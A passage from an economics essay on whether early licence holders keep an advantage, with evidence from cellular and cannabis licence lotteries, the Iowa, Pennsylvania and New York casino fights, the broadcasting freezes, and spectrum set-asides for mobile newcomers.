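Kwerel and Williams expected this to happen under any method of awarding licences. They argued that if holders may sell, the first assignment has little effect on who eventually owns the licences. The 30 largest markets help test this, because the commission chose among rival applicants there by hearing, supposedly on merit. *Spectrum Auctions Do Not Raise the Price of Wireless Services* (Kwerel, 2000) lists the first sale of each licence in those markets. By 1998, at least 25 of the 30 licences for firms from outside the telephone business had been sold, and so had 13 of the telephone companies' licences. So hearings did not keep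 licences with their first holders either. Many of the sales date from 1995, however, which suggests that they included large companies buying each other as well as small holders selling for a profit.

The sales made little difference to the prices customers paid. Kwerel found that cellular prices averaged 12% lower in the three years after a sale than in the three years before, while prices in markets without sales fell by 10%. A firm that paid millions for a licence can't charge more than a firm that got one free, because customers don't care what the licence cost.

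Buyers of cellular licences often earned more than the ordinary return that Tullock's account predicts. Hazlett, citing his paper with Michaels, reports that licence prices in the major deals rose almost continuously between 1985 and 1990, because mobile telephones were more popular than the market had expected. Lottery winners who sold early therefore missed part of the gain.

Far fewer winners sold in Washington, where Hollenbeck and Giroldo counted only 32 licences that changed hands during the period they studied. Nobody could own more than three shops, so a large company had little to gain from buying out the winners, and a cannabis shop doesn't need to connect with shops in other cities. The difference suggests a cap on holdings does much more than a lottery to keep first-round holders in the market, though cannabis licences can also change hands often, as they did in Illinois.

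### When chance decides the date

Both governments used lotteries to decide which firms got a licence, but neither set out to randomise when firms got one, so comparing winners with losers can't measure the effect of a head start. Measuring that effect requires comparing firms that received the same licence at different times for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Washington's draws came close to providing this by accident. The lottery ranked applicants, and HeraldNet's *Lottery to decide who gets marijuana store licenses* reported that the state would turn to the first runner-up if a winner proved ineligible. *Three Essays on Entry Timing*, a Purdue University dissertation, treats the order in which shops entered each local market as random and examines how long the first ones stayed ahead. The advantage lasted only four quarters and was more likely to appear in markets with stronger rivalry.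 Hollenbeck and Giroldo also mention a 2020 paper by Cirik and Makadok that uses the lottery to study how entry order affects profits.

The four-quarter result is the most direct evidence for the view that early advantages fade, but it has two weaknesses. First, the order of opening was not purely random. Evan Bush of the Seattle Times blamed slow openings on unprepared applicants as well as on permits and the difficulty of finding legal sites, so the first shops may have had better managers. That would have exaggerated the early advantage, which faded anyway. The second and more serious weakness is that all these shops came from the same round. Opening a few months before other shops in a city is a much smaller advantage than the three years that Illinois cultivation centres had without craft competitors. Cannabis customers also switch more easily than mobile customers did.

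Washington's second round might have provided a better test, but its entrants were probably not a random group. In July 2015 the state raised the limit from 334 shops to 556, and the largest limit for any one city doubled from 21 to 42. Hollenbeck and Giroldo write that the state awarded the new licences mostly according to the original draws. If so, applicants just below the first cut-off were as good on average as those just above it and simply got in later, so comparing the two groups in 2020 would measure the effect of a head start of a year or more. But the regulator announced that it would process new applications from October 2015 under priority criteria set by law (notice reproduced in Cannabis Business Times' *Washington Now Accepting Retail Marijuana License Applications*). The extra licences were also meant partly for existing medical shops, so some later entrants had experience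 that the first winners lacked.

A proper experiment would be fairly simple. A state would rank all qualified applicants by lot in each of, say, 60 cities. The first group in each city would get licences at once, and the next group would get identical licences after one year in half the cities and three years in the other half. Researchers would follow every licence for ten years, whoever owned it, and record sale prices separately. They would also count licences that never led to a shop. If the gap between the two groups closed within a few years of the second opening, the head start did not entrench anybody. If the gap remained, and was wider in the cities with the three-year delay, being early would be the cause of the gap.

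Ontario may be the closest real case. According to the trade magazine Cannabis Retailer, the province held a lottery for 25 cannabis shops in January 2019 and planned a second for 42 more that July, before opening the market to everyone. No study seems to have compared the two groups. They entered separate lotteries, so a researcher would first have to show that the applicants were similar. When the magazine checked, 24 of the 25 first-wave winners were fully licensed, but only 33 of the 42 second-wave winners had authorisation for a shop. Comparing only the shops that opened would therefore exclude more second-wave failures and make later entrants look stronger than they were.

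## Do first licensees shape the later rules? Casinos, broadcasting and cannabis

Lotteries can show what a licence earns, but a holder may also use its position to influence who gets the next one. Stigler expected established firms to be good at this, while Carpenter and Moss warned against inferring such influence from the outcome alone. Casinos are a good place to look for evidence because each new one needs a public decision and existing operators usually state their views openly.

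### Iowa: seven attempts to stop one casino

Cedar Rapids, Iowa's second-largest city, spent more than a decade trying to get a casino. Voters in surrounding Linn County approved one in 2013, and Peninsula Pacific Entertainment, which had already developed casinos elsewhere in Iowa, offered to build it. The project's main opponent was Elite Casino Resorts, which owns the nearby Riverside casino. Elite's chief executive, Dan Kehl, argued that a new casino would mostly take revenue from existing ones.

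Opponents tried seven times to stop the project, and the first three attempts worked.

| Date | What opponents wanted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Refusal of the first application | The regulator refused it |
| 2017 | Refusal of the second application | The regulator refused it |
| May 2022 | A two-year moratorium on new licences | Passed 35–11 in the Senate and 60–23 in the House |
| April 2024 | An extension of the moratorium to 2029 | Passed the House, but the Senate adjourned without a vote |
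| November 2024 | A ruling that the county's 2021 referendum was invalid | The regulator declined to consider it, 4–1 |
| January 2025 | A moratorium until mid-2030 | Passed the House 68–31, then died in a Senate committee |
| 2025 | A court order against the licence | A judge rejected the suit in June |

The state regulator, the Iowa Racing and Gaming Commission, itself refused Cedar Rapids a casino license the first two times. According to Corridor Business Journal's *Cedar Rapids gets casino license on third try*, the commissioners largely accepted the argument that the state's market was saturated. The refusals benefited existing casinos, but they followed the commission's normal procedure, which includes considering market saturation.

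The 2022 moratorium did not follow that procedure. The commission had announced in March that it would take applications again, and it planned to set a deadline on 2 June. In the last days of the session, legislators added the moratorium to a larger gambling bill, effective 1 June. The Iowa Gaming Association, which represents the 19 state-licensed casinos, supported the moratorium, according to The Gazette's *Iowa lawmakers put brakes on Cedar Rapids casino license* (2022). But the association's president told the columnist Dorman (2022), in *Iowa's casino cartel strikes again*, that the association had taken no position on whether it wanted the moratorium, though some members had pushed for it.

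Dorman also reported that Elite's political action committee had given $20,500 since 2016 to the state senate campaigns of Roby Smith, who sponsored the amendment. Smith represented Davenport, where Elite owns another casino. Donations spread over six years look more like steady support for a local senator than payment for one amendment, so they are weak evidence of influence. The association's admission that some members had asked for the moratorium is better evidence. The commissioners were unhappy about the moratorium. *Iowa gaming regulators 'disappointed' in casino moratorium* (Payne, 2022) quotes one as saying that politics would be part of the industry if the governor signed the bill. The Gazette (2022) reported that she signed it.

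The moratorium delayed the casino by about two years. Peninsula Pacific applied in August 2024, soon after it expired, and won its licence on 6 February 2025. The company might have lost again in 2022, so the delay may not have hurt its chances. All five commissioners who voted in 2025 had joined since the 2017 refusal, and the chair said he would probably have voted no in 2014 and 2017, when the proposals were for little more than a casino.

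Marquette Advisors, a consultant the commission hired, estimated that the new casino would cost Riverside $34 million a year, or 26% of its gambling revenue. By that estimate, two years without the casino were worth about $68 million to Riverside. But Peninsula Pacific's consultant put the loss at about $3 million.

*Casino moratorium passes Iowa House* (Lang, 2025) reports that the 2025 bill would have made the commission reject any casino that cut an existing one's receipts by 10% or more. If $34 million is 26% of Riverside's revenue, the total is about $131 million, and a $3 million loss is about 2%. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the choice of consultant would practically have decided the outcome. The rule would also have protected each casino separately, no matter how much the state as a whole stood to gain.

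Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa Senate committee killed a bill that would block proposed casino* (2025) reports that too few Senate Republicans supported the bill. The existing casinos had kept lobbying. A representative of Elite was among those who spoke against the project at a hearing that January (Daily Freeman-Journal, 2025). The mayor of Cedar Rapids said that casino operators had spent millions of dollars on advertisements and text messages, but she was campaigning for the project and gave no financial accounts to support the figure.

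Riverside did not appeal after a judge upheld the licence (Hunter, 2025, *Riverside Casino fails to file appeal decision, allowing Cedar Crossings Casino construction*). Cedar Crossings was due to open on 19 November 2026, twelve years after the first refusal (Marquez, 2026, *Hard-fought Cedar Rapids casino will open next month*). Elite grew by buying an existing licensee. It now owns the former Catfish Bend casino in Burlington (Iowa Racing and Gaming Commission, 2026).

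### Pennsylvania: a round for existing licensees

In 2017 Pennsylvania authorised up to ten satellite casinos, smaller sites with at most 750 slot machines, and auctioned the right to apply for them. Existing casino companies had the first chance to bid. Under the law, reproduced in Justia's *Conduct of auctions* (2022), the regulator could admit other bidders only after a follow-up auction had drawn no bids, and even then it did not have to.

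Firms that already held casino licences won all five of Pennsylvania's successful Category 4 casino auctions in 2018, for a total of $127 million. According to the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *No Bids Received Today at Gaming Control Board's Category 4 Casino Auction* (2019), a 2019 law required more auctions, again for current licensees only, which would stop if one drew no bids. The first drew none. Five of the ten licences were then still unsold, and no outside firm had been able to bid for any of them.

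Even so, the existing casinos disagreed among themselves. The law barred a company from building a satellite within 25 miles of a competitor's casino. Penn National Gaming sued a day before the first auction because its casino near Harrisburg is in a fairly rural area and drew more than two-thirds of its customers from outside that radius, according to the Times News. Casinos closer together had overlapping zones, which protected them much better. Penn National said the expansion would cost it $34 million a year, according to Law360's *Mountainview Thoroughbred Racing Association, LLC v. Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board et al* (2018).

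The next day, Penn National won the auction with a bid of $50.1 million, about eighteen months of the revenue it expected to lose. Its vice-president, Eric Schippers, told CBS News, in *PA Casino Operator Sues To Block Mini-Casinos*, that the bid was meant to "play defense with one eye towards offense". WITF's *York County’s chance at a mini-casino could get sunk* (2018) reports him saying that the company could not let a competitor in while the lawsuit went on. This is very close to the pre-emption that Gilbert and Newbery described. Penn National later won a second licence for $7,500,003, three dollars above the minimum, and then dropped the suit, according to a reposted trade story, New Bonus Casino's *Penn National Gaming drops lawsuit v. PA mini-casinos* (2018).

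The state also did well, raising more than $100 million from five licences when its budget had counted on at least that much from ten. A government short of money may therefore favour existing licensees without much lobbying, because they will pay to keep rivals out, so it is hard to tell from the terms of the law who asked for them. An open auction might have raised even more, since the $7,500,003 bid suggests that few firms were competing by the end.

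### New York: two head starts

New York planned its casino rounds to give the first licensees a head start. In 2013 voters approved up to seven casinos, and the state let four open upstate between 2016 and 2018 before licensing any around New York City. *What's the Deal With Downstate Casinos?* (New York City Independent Budget Office, 2025) describes the head start as deliberate and meant to help the upstate economy. State law, as given in Public.Law's *N.Y. Racing, Pari-Mutuel Wagering and Breeding Law Section 1311*, set a seven-year exclusivity period and let the early licensees recover money if the state broke it.

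Despite their head start, three of the four upstate casinos reached only 50 to 60% of the gambling revenue they had forecast. An exclusive period is worth little if there are too few customers, and these casinos also competed with tribal casinos that the state did not license.

The firms that gained most from the delay already ran gambling halls at two racetracks, one at Aqueduct in Queens and one in Yonkers, just north of the city. The halls had slot-type machines but no live table games. Hegarty (2014) reported that in December 2014 the board choosing the upstate sites refused to allow a casino in Orange County, about 50 miles from the city, because it would take revenue from these two halls. One of the rejected applicants was Genting, which runs the Aqueduct hall. The refusal protected Genting's existing business against its wishes, so it is poor evidence of capture.

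In 2022 the state authorised three full casino licences in the city region. The horse-racing industry, which receives a share of the halls' revenue, secured a budget provision protecting those payments. U.S. Trotting News' *New York lawmakers approve accelerated timetable for casinos* (2022) called this a major lobbying win. A group that depended on the early licences therefore also had influence over the later ones.

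Eight companies applied in 2025. Each needed the support of two-thirds of a committee of elected officials or their appointees. The committees rejected all three Manhattan proposals and one in Brooklyn, and approved both racetrack casinos unanimously. The Budget Office attributes the light opposition in Yonkers to the casino already there. This advantage of being early requires no lobbying, because the neighbours have already accepted the business.

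Then MGM, which owned the Yonkers hall, withdrew its $2.3 billion bid. In a statement carried by CBS News, it said that four proposals close together had reduced its expected returns, and that it had planned on a 30-year licence. According to the Associated Press's *Casino plans for Mets ballpark and golf course Trump once ran* (2025), the state awarded the three licences on 15 December 2025 to Genting's Resorts World at Aqueduct and two newcomers, one beside the Mets' baseball stadium and one on a Bronx golf course.

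Newcomers thus won two of the three licences, but Resorts World got a second head start. It had based its bid on how soon it could open (Queens Eagle, *Queens’ two casino plans clear penultimate hurdle*, 2025), and its live tables were running by April 2026 (Associated Press, *New York City’s first full casino with live table games opens*, 2026). *NYS Gaming Commission Approves Three Casino Licenses in the Bronx and Queens* (Jordan, 2025) gives mid-2030 as the expected opening date for the other two. Resorts World would therefore be the only full casino in the city for about four years, although all three licences date from the same day. Each licensee owed the state $500 million at once, so a long wait for revenue costs a newcomer much more than a firm that is already taking bets.

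### Atlantic City and the state line

A casino company's influence usually ends at the state border. New Jersey allowed casinos only in Atlantic City, where the first opened in 1978, and for years these were the only legal casinos in the eastern United States. Their revenue peaked at about $5.2 billion in 2006, and Pennsylvania's first casino opened that November. Four of Atlantic City's twelve casinos closed in 2014, and by 2015 the city's casino-floor revenue had fallen to about $2.4 billion.

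The recession that began in late 2007 also reduced gambling, so Pennsylvania was not the only cause of the decline. But revenue kept falling long after the recession ended, and in 2024 the casino floors took in only about $2.8 billion. Pennsylvania's gambling industry, including its online games, now pays the state roughly that much each year in taxes and fees.

Atlantic City kept its monopoly within New Jersey throughout. In 2016 the state's voters rejected a plan for two casinos in the north, near New York, by more than three to one. State law still protected the early licensees from rivals within the state, but it no longer protected their revenue. The Iowa debate shows that legislators understand this problem. One opponent of the 2022 moratorium said it would let Nebraska get further ahead and hurt the casinos of western Iowa, which were among the firms it was supposed to help.

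### Radio and television

American broadcasting is the classic case for the theory that first licensees get the rules they want, and historians still argue about it. Until 1926, Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover assigned frequencies to radio stations. That year a court held that he had no power to enforce the assignments, and within months about 200 new stations went on the air, many of which interfered with older ones.

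The Radio Act of February 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission to license stations. The act gave no special treatment to stations already on the air. Their old licences lapsed, and every applicant had to give up any claim to own a frequency. But the commission started from the existing stations, gave most of them temporary licences and decided against widening the broadcast band to make room for more.

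Hazlett's 1990 article, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, argued that this arrangement suited the larger broadcasters, who accepted regulation because it limited entry, and politicians, who gained influence over a powerful medium. He argued that interference did not require a licensing system, because courts could have protected whoever used a frequency first. An Illinois court had begun to do so in late 1926, in a case brought by the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, but on his account Congress stepped in before such rights could become established.

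In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the decision on widening the broadcast band. They found that opposition went well beyond the big broadcasters. One ordinary reason was that listeners' existing sets could not receive the extra frequencies. In a 2003 article, Moss and Michael Fein had argued that Congress rejected private ownership of frequencies mainly because it feared that a few companies would control public opinion.

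Hazlett's account of who benefited is more convincing than his critics', but they cast doubt on whether the benefit explains the decision. It is also hard to treat radio as a case of early licensees protecting themselves, because many of the stations that lost out were early too. In 1928 the commission told 164 stations to show why they should keep their licences, and dozens went off the air. Small and educational stations suffered most, while the networks' affiliates did well. Size and good equipment seem to have mattered more than the date of the first licence.

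Television had a much clearer divide between early and late firms. On 30 September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission stopped granting permits for new stations because signals were travelling further than expected and interfering with each other. It expected the freeze to last some months, but it also had to decide on colour, new channels and space for educational stations, and did not lift the freeze until April 1952. Until then, only the 108 stations that already had permits could broadcast.

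During the freeze, the share of American households with a television rose from about 2% in 1949 to about 34% in 1952. By the measure Bijwaard and colleagues used for mobile telephones, this gave the early stations a very large head start, because a third of the eventual audience arrived while no newcomer could enter. When the freeze ended, the early stations kept their places in the original VHF band, and the commission put many newcomers on UHF channels, which most sets could not receive. Congress did not require sets to receive both until 1964. DuMont, a fourth television network that had struggled to find stations to carry its programmes, closed in the mid-1950s.

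The freeze on new television licenses had a real engineering cause, and the existing stations do not seem to have asked for it. The 1952 plan gives more reason to suspect favoritism. The commission considered giving some cities only UHF channels, which would have put old and new stations there on equal terms, but it mostly left existing stations on their channels. It had a sound reason, since moving them would have disrupted service to millions of viewers, but the audience was that large because of the freeze. A delay that no company asked for can therefore give early licensees an advantage that later seems too disruptive to undo.

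### Buying the rules directly: cannabis ballots

Some American states let voters change the law or constitution, so companies can put their preferred rules on the ballot. In Ohio in 2015, a group called ResponsibleOhio proposed a constitutional amendment, Issue 3, to legalise cannabis. It would have limited commercial growing to ten named pieces of land controlled by investors who funded the campaign, which cost about $20 million. These investors did not yet hold licences but were trying to reserve the first round for themselves.

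Issue 3 lost by about 64% to 36%. Some voters would have rejected any legalisation, but the monopoly also seems to have hurt the measure, since some supporters of legal cannabis opposed it. Voters narrowly passed a rival measure, which the legislature had put on the same ballot to keep private monopolies out of the constitution. Ohioans legalised adult use in 2023 with 57% of the vote, under a law without the ten sites. The first adult sales, in August 2024, were at existing medical dispensaries, so early licensees still got a head start.

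In Florida, the sponsor already held a first-round license. Trulieve, the state's largest medical cannabis company, gave more than $140 million to the 2024 campaign for Amendment 3, more than 90% of what the campaign raised. The amendment would have let existing medical companies sell to all adults and let the legislature decide whether to license anyone else. About 56% of voters supported it, but Florida requires 60% for a constitutional amendment.

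A majority of voters was therefore willing to give the medical companies a head start, at least in exchange for legal cannabis. Governor Ron DeSantis campaigned hard against the amendment, arguing partly that it would serve one company, so Trulieve's funding probably lost it some votes. No one can say whether it lost the amendment the four more points it needed to pass, or whether the amendment would have come near 56% without that funding.

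The industry can suffer these defeats and still control its own regulation, because a ballot campaign makes the sponsor's interest a public issue, while a canopy limit or an application deadline gets very little attention. *A policy playbook for building and fixing adult-use cannabis markets* (Pérez-Dávila, Iliff and Hahn, 2026) calls industry capture a structural feature of state cannabis regulation, because the industry has more lasting political influence than health and consumer groups. That claim compares the industry with everybody else, and an industry that is strong against health groups may still be divided between early and late licensees, as in the dispute over craft growers in Illinois.

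### What the statistical studies add

Case histories tend to cover the most dramatic fights. Multi-state studies are less prone to this, but they usually measure something narrower than the outcome of a licensing round.

In a 2005 article, Tomaso Duso studied the American cellular industry, where some states regulated the prices of the first two operators and others did not. Comparing prices in the two groups would be misleading if operators had helped decide which states regulated, so he modelled the decision and the prices together. He found evidence that lobbying helped operators avoid regulation where it would have lowered prices. This suggests that first-round licensees influenced the rules on their own prices, but not that they kept newcomers out.

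Rui de Figueiredo and Geoff Edwards studied entry more directly in a 2007 paper on local telephone service. New firms had to rent parts of the old companies' networks, and state regulators set the rent. Regulators tended to set higher rents where the old companies gave more to state politicians relative to the newcomers. Contributions may partly reflect influence a company already has, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Newcomers' contributions also mattered, which supports the later version of Stigler's theory, in which several interests compete.

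The best evidence that protected firms can delay rule changes comes from bank branching. Many states once restricted banks from opening branches, which protected small local banks from larger ones. States lifted these restrictions at different times from the 1970s on. Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan found in 1999 that states did so later where small banks held more of the market, as Stigler's theory would suggest. But new technology such as cash machines made local protection worth less, and nearly every state had lifted the restrictions by the early 1990s, so small banks mostly influenced when they ended.

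### When the market really is full

Existing licensees who say that a market is saturated may be right. N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that when entry has a large fixed cost, free entry can produce too many firms. A newcomer gains from all its sales, including those it takes from rivals, while society gains only from the additional sales and any improvement for customers.

The Iowa forecasts illustrate this. The Innovation Group, another consultant hired by the regulator, expected the Cedar Rapids casino to take in $116.6 million a year, of which $56 million would come from existing casinos. If 30% of revenue is left after running costs, the owner earns about $35 million a year on a $275 million building, a return of nearly 13%. But the state's casinos together earn only about $18 million more, a return of less than 7%. An investor could reasonably build the casino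 even if a planner who counted only the industry's profits would not.

That sum leaves out the benefit to customers of a shorter drive and a newer casino, and the effects of more gambling. Iowa casinos also give part of their revenue to local charities, and the commissioners had to weigh one county's loss against another's gain, so it isn't obvious who was right. Alan Ostergren, who cast the only vote against the licence, thought the extra tax revenue was too small to justify disrupting existing casinos, and he had no apparent reason to favour Elite.

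One thing that helps to separate a sound argument from a self-serving one is whether the firm acts on it. A licensee that really thinks a market is full should not add capacity there itself. Penn National complained that satellite casinos would take its customers, but it then bought two of them. The purchases may have been defensive, but they show that the company expected somebody to make money from a new site.

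The estimates also matter, especially who paid for them. In Iowa, the applicant's consultant estimated that 26% of the new casino's revenue would come from other casinos in the state, while the Innovation Group estimated 48%. The two consultants hired by the regulator roughly agreed on how much existing casinos would lose, and both found a net gain for the state. Independent forecasts can still be badly wrong, as revenue forecasts for the upstate New York casinos were, so a regulator should publish them and check them afterwards.

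The form of the rule also fits a concern about saturation poorly. That concern calls for a study and a decision on each application, which Iowa's commission was already providing. Legislators instead banned all new licences for a fixed period, adding the ban without explanation days before applications were due to open. Of all the cases here, the 2022 moratorium comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because some licensees asked for it, it overrode a regulator that was about to act, and it moved policy in the licensees' favour. Even so, legislators may have sincerely believed the saturation argument, and the advantage lasted only two years.

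Riverside's owner forecast that the Cedar Rapids casino would cut Riverside's revenue by about a quarter, while the applicant forecast a fall of 2%. Riverside's results over the next few years will show which forecast was closer. Judging whether the state should have issued the licence requires comparing the combined revenue of all Iowa's casinos, not just Riverside's, with what it would have been without Cedar Rapids. New casinos in Nebraska and Illinois will make that hard to estimate.

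## Can later rounds be designed to undo a head start?

Iowa and Pennsylvania used later rounds to protect their existing casinos. Other governments have tried to help newcomers catch up by reserving licences for them, limiting what incumbents may hold, letting newcomers open first, charging incumbents for their head start, or letting the old licences expire and inviting new bids. Mobile telephony has the longest record, and some of its newcomers have now had twenty years to succeed or fail.

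### Licences that only newcomers can buy

When Britain began planning its 3G auction in 1997, it had four mobile operators and expected to sell four licences. Binmore and Klemperer, who led the economists advising the government, describe the problem in *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2002). Their team designed a two-stage auction to attract outside bidders, but replaced it with a simpler one when a fifth licence became available and the government could reserve a licence for a newcomer. The rules also guaranteed the newcomer roaming, so its customers could use an incumbent's older network wherever its own had no coverage.

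Britain's 2000 auction of 3G licences reserved one of the five for a newcomer and raised £22.5 billion. Thirteen firms bid, nine of them newcomers. Firms could switch between licences, so competition for the reserved one raised the price of the others. RCR Wireless (2000) reported near the end of the bidding that a newcomer, NTL Mobile, was the top bidder for one of the four open licences, but the incumbents eventually won them all. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate, got the reserved licence for £4.38 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ringing tills*. Vodafone paid £5.96 billion for a licence with almost the same amount of the most useful spectrum, so the reservation gave Hutchison a discount of about a quarter.

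Hutchison's network, Three, opened in March 2003 and undercut its rivals. *The licensing of mobile operators in European markets* (Curwen and Whalley, 2015) puts its market share at almost 15% in 2012, although the 8.95 million customers it lists would be nearer 11% of British subscriptions. Judging by the order-of-entry estimates, either figure is high for a firm that arrived when most people already had a phone. But Three depended on a rich parent willing to lose money for years.

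By 2024 Three and Vodafone wanted to merge their British businesses. They argued that both were too small to earn enough for sustained investment, according to the *Summary of phase 1 decision* by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews British mergers. The CMA's *Summary of final report* concluded that the merger would probably reduce competition, but could increase it in the long run if the companies carried out their promised network investment. The CMA approved the merger on condition that they follow an eight-year network plan and cap some tariffs for three years, as its *How we are investigating the Vodafone/Three potential merger* explains. Macfarlanes' *Three is the magic number* contrasts this with Three's earlier attempt to buy another rival, O2, when the CMA wanted a new fourth operator in return.

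The merger closed on 31 May 2025, according to Which?'s *Vodafone-Three Merger* (2024). Pearson's *The merger of Vodafone and Three* puts the combined company's market share at about 35%, ahead of BT at 31% and Virgin Media O2 at 23%. Two of the original four operators had already merged in 2010, so Britain now has three networks, one fewer than before the auction. The reserved licence gave customers a cheap alternative for 22 years, but it did not create a company that could survive independently.

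Most of Europe's 3G newcomers did much worse. Curwen and Whalley count 46 of them in 53 countries and territories, and only 25 had opened a network by the end of 2014. Two of the 14 newcomers that won 4G licences had opened one. Curwen and Whalley conclude that new entry had very little effect on competition overall.

France is the main exception. In 2009 it awarded a fourth licence to the internet provider Iliad for €240 million, compared with the €619 million each incumbent had paid. Iliad's Free Mobile launched in January 2012 and had 7.2% of the market 11 months later, taken almost entirely from the market leader, Orange. Marc Bourreau, Yutec Sun and Frank Verboven found in a 2021 paper that customers gained considerably, partly because all three incumbents responded with cheap brands of their own. They argue that the incumbents had tacitly avoided offering such brands before. Customers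 can therefore gain much more from a newcomer than its market share suggests.

### Canada's set-aside and the American C block

In 2008, Canada reserved 40 of the 105 megahertz in a spectrum auction for firms with less than 10% of national mobile revenue. At the time, Rogers, Bell and Telus had about 95% of customers. The newcomers could not sell the reserved spectrum to those three companies for five years, so the rule prevented such sales only temporarily.

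Several newcomers won licences, but few lasted. Public Mobile sold itself to Telus in 2013. Mobilicity sought protection from its creditors that year, and Rogers bought it in 2015. Shaw, a cable company, never built a network with the licences it had bought for C$190 million, and Rogers later acquired much of that spectrum too. Wind Mobile survived with fewer than a million customers, and Shaw bought it for C$1.6 billion in 2016 and renamed it Freedom. When Rogers bought Shaw in 2023, the government insisted that Freedom go to Quebecor, a cable and media company that had won its own reserved licences in 2008. Quebecor now has more than four million mobile lines and is the only set-aside winner to become a large operator. The three incumbents still have well over four-fifths of the market.

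Customers paid less where a newcomer established itself. In 2019, Canada's Competition Bureau reported that the three incumbents' prices were 35% to 40% lower in areas where a smaller rival had more than 5.5% of the market. These rivals may have chosen areas that differed in other ways, but such a large gap is hard to explain without their presence.

In 1996, the United States reserved a class of licences, the C block, for smaller firms. Bidders could have no more than $125 million in yearly revenue and $500 million in assets. Small businesses got a 25% discount, put down 10% of the price and had ten years to pay the government the rest.

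These loans made it rational to bid more than a licence's expected value. Suppose a licence is equally likely to turn out to be worth 160 or 40, an average of 100. A firm that pays cash will bid up to 100. A firm that puts down only 10% can keep the licence if it is worth 160 and default if it is worth 40. It will bid up to about 145, because at that price it is equally likely to gain about 15 or lose its deposit of about 15.

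C-block winners bid about $10 billion, more than twice as much per person covered as large companies had paid for the same amount of spectrum a year earlier. Investors then lost enthusiasm for wireless companies. NextWave, which had bid $4.7 billion for 63 licences, filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled its licences and resold them in 2001 for almost $16 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law did not allow the cancellation. NextWave gave some spectrum back and sold most of the rest to Cingular and Verizon, two of the companies that C-block winners were meant to compete with. Most of the spectrum had gone unused for about eight years.

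General Wireless, another bankrupt C-block winner, did much better. It had bid $1.06 billion, but a bankruptcy court cut the debt to $166 million because the licences had lost so much value before the company received them. It was later renamed MetroPCS and had about nine million customers by the end of 2012, shortly before it merged with T-Mobile. A small newcomer that owes the government a billion dollars can't easily borrow another billion to build a network. Binmore and Klemperer doubt that many firms give up profitable investments because they cannot raise money, and they may be right about large companies such as Vodafone.

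### Limits and duties on incumbents

The American spectrum cap, adopted in 1994, limited a company to 45 of the 180 megahertz available for mobile service in any area, so there had to be at least four owners. A cellular operator already had 25 megahertz, so it could not buy one of the large new PCS licences, which were 30 megahertz each, in its own territory. By the end of 2000, about three-quarters of Americans lived in counties with five or more operators.

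The FCC raised its spectrum cap in 2001 and dropped it in 2003. Within three years Cingular had bought AT&T Wireless, and Sprint had merged with Nextel. The FCC's average HHI for local markets, a measure of concentration, rose from 2,151 in 2003 to 2,848 in 2008, equivalent to going from about 4.6 equal-sized firms to 3.5. Revenue per minute still fell, from 47 cents in 1994 to 11 cents in 2002 and about 5 cents in 2008. The cap clearly kept more firms in the market, but its effect on prices is much harder to establish.

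The United States now has three national mobile networks. When T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, the government required the companies to help Dish, a satellite-television firm, build a fourth. In 2025 Dish's parent company agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for about $40 billion.

Requiring incumbents to offer roaming helps newcomers whose networks cover only a few cities, but it does little by itself. Curwen and Whalley list 22 newcomers to second-generation service in Europe between 2005 and 2010, and these could generally rely on national roaming. Outside the tiny markets of Guernsey and Jersey, only one, in Macedonia, had overtaken an incumbent. The most successful had about 30% of their market, and the average was much lower. The price of roaming matters as much as the right to it. Canada required incumbents to offer roaming from 2008, but Parliament did not cap the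 rates until 2014, after two of the newcomers had failed.

Number portability, the right to keep a phone number when changing operator, removes one of the switching costs that protect early firms. It became compulsory in the United States in November 2003. In a 2011 paper, Minjung Park compared plans before and after the change and found that average prices fell by about 1% for the smallest plans, almost 5% for medium plans and almost 7% for the largest. We would expect this pattern if the heaviest users had the most to gain from switching. The price drops were modest, but customers got them without waiting for anyone to build a network.

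Number portability may not help smaller firms. Mengze Shi, Jeongwen Chiang and Byong-Duk Rhee argued in 2006, using evidence from Hong Kong, that it can increase concentration where operators charge less for calls within their own network. Customers who are free to switch may move to the largest network.

South Korea introduced number portability in stages. Customers of SK Telecom, the oldest and largest operator, could take their numbers elsewhere from January 2004, those of the second-largest operator from July 2004, and those of the smallest from January 2005. SK's share fell from about 54% to 51% during 2004, while the smallest firm's grew from about 14% to 17%. SK had also promised to keep its share near 52%, so not all of the drop came from portability. SK's share then hardly changed for years.

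Some regulators have also let newcomers charge higher termination rates, the fees one network pays another for connecting a call to its customer. In 2007 the British regulator, Ofcom, set a target of 5.9 pence a minute for Three and 5.1 pence for the other four operators. If a typical Three customer received 100 minutes of calls a month from other networks, the difference was worth 80 pence a month, about 4% of the £21 or so that Three earned from each customer. Callers on other networks paid for it. Poland's fourth operator, P4, had a much larger rate advantage and reached 17% of the market in about five years, but it also charged low prices in a growing market. In 2009 the European Commission recommended letting newcomers charge higher rates for at most four years.

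### Letting newcomers open first

New York's 2021 cannabis law reversed the usual order. The state reserved the first shops for people with some business experience and a past cannabis conviction in their family. The first shop opened on 29 December 2022, and medical cannabis companies could not sell to all adults until a year later. Each could then run at most three shops selling to all adults and had to pay the state up to $20 million in stages.

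The programme started very slowly, and Governor Kathy Hochul called the rollout a "disaster". The state had promised to find and fit out shops for the winners, but raised the money late. Lawsuits by applicants excluded by the rules froze licensing in several regions in late 2022, and again across the state in August 2023. By the end of 2023 only about 40 shops had opened. They had sold roughly $160 million of cannabis, while growers had crops they couldn't sell. In New York City, well over a thousand unlicensed shops served customers instead.

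The state has since recovered much of the lost ground. Collins, in *Equity Program Outcomes in State Cannabis Markets*, reports 582 open shops and more than $1.69 billion in sales for 2025. In the third quarter, annualized sales per shop were $7.0 million for the medical companies, $4.7 million for the reserved first wave, and $3.0 million for the broader equity group. The medical companies have the highest sales per shop, but there are only about ten of them. Even thirty shops at $7.0 million each would sell $210 million a year, about an eighth of the market.

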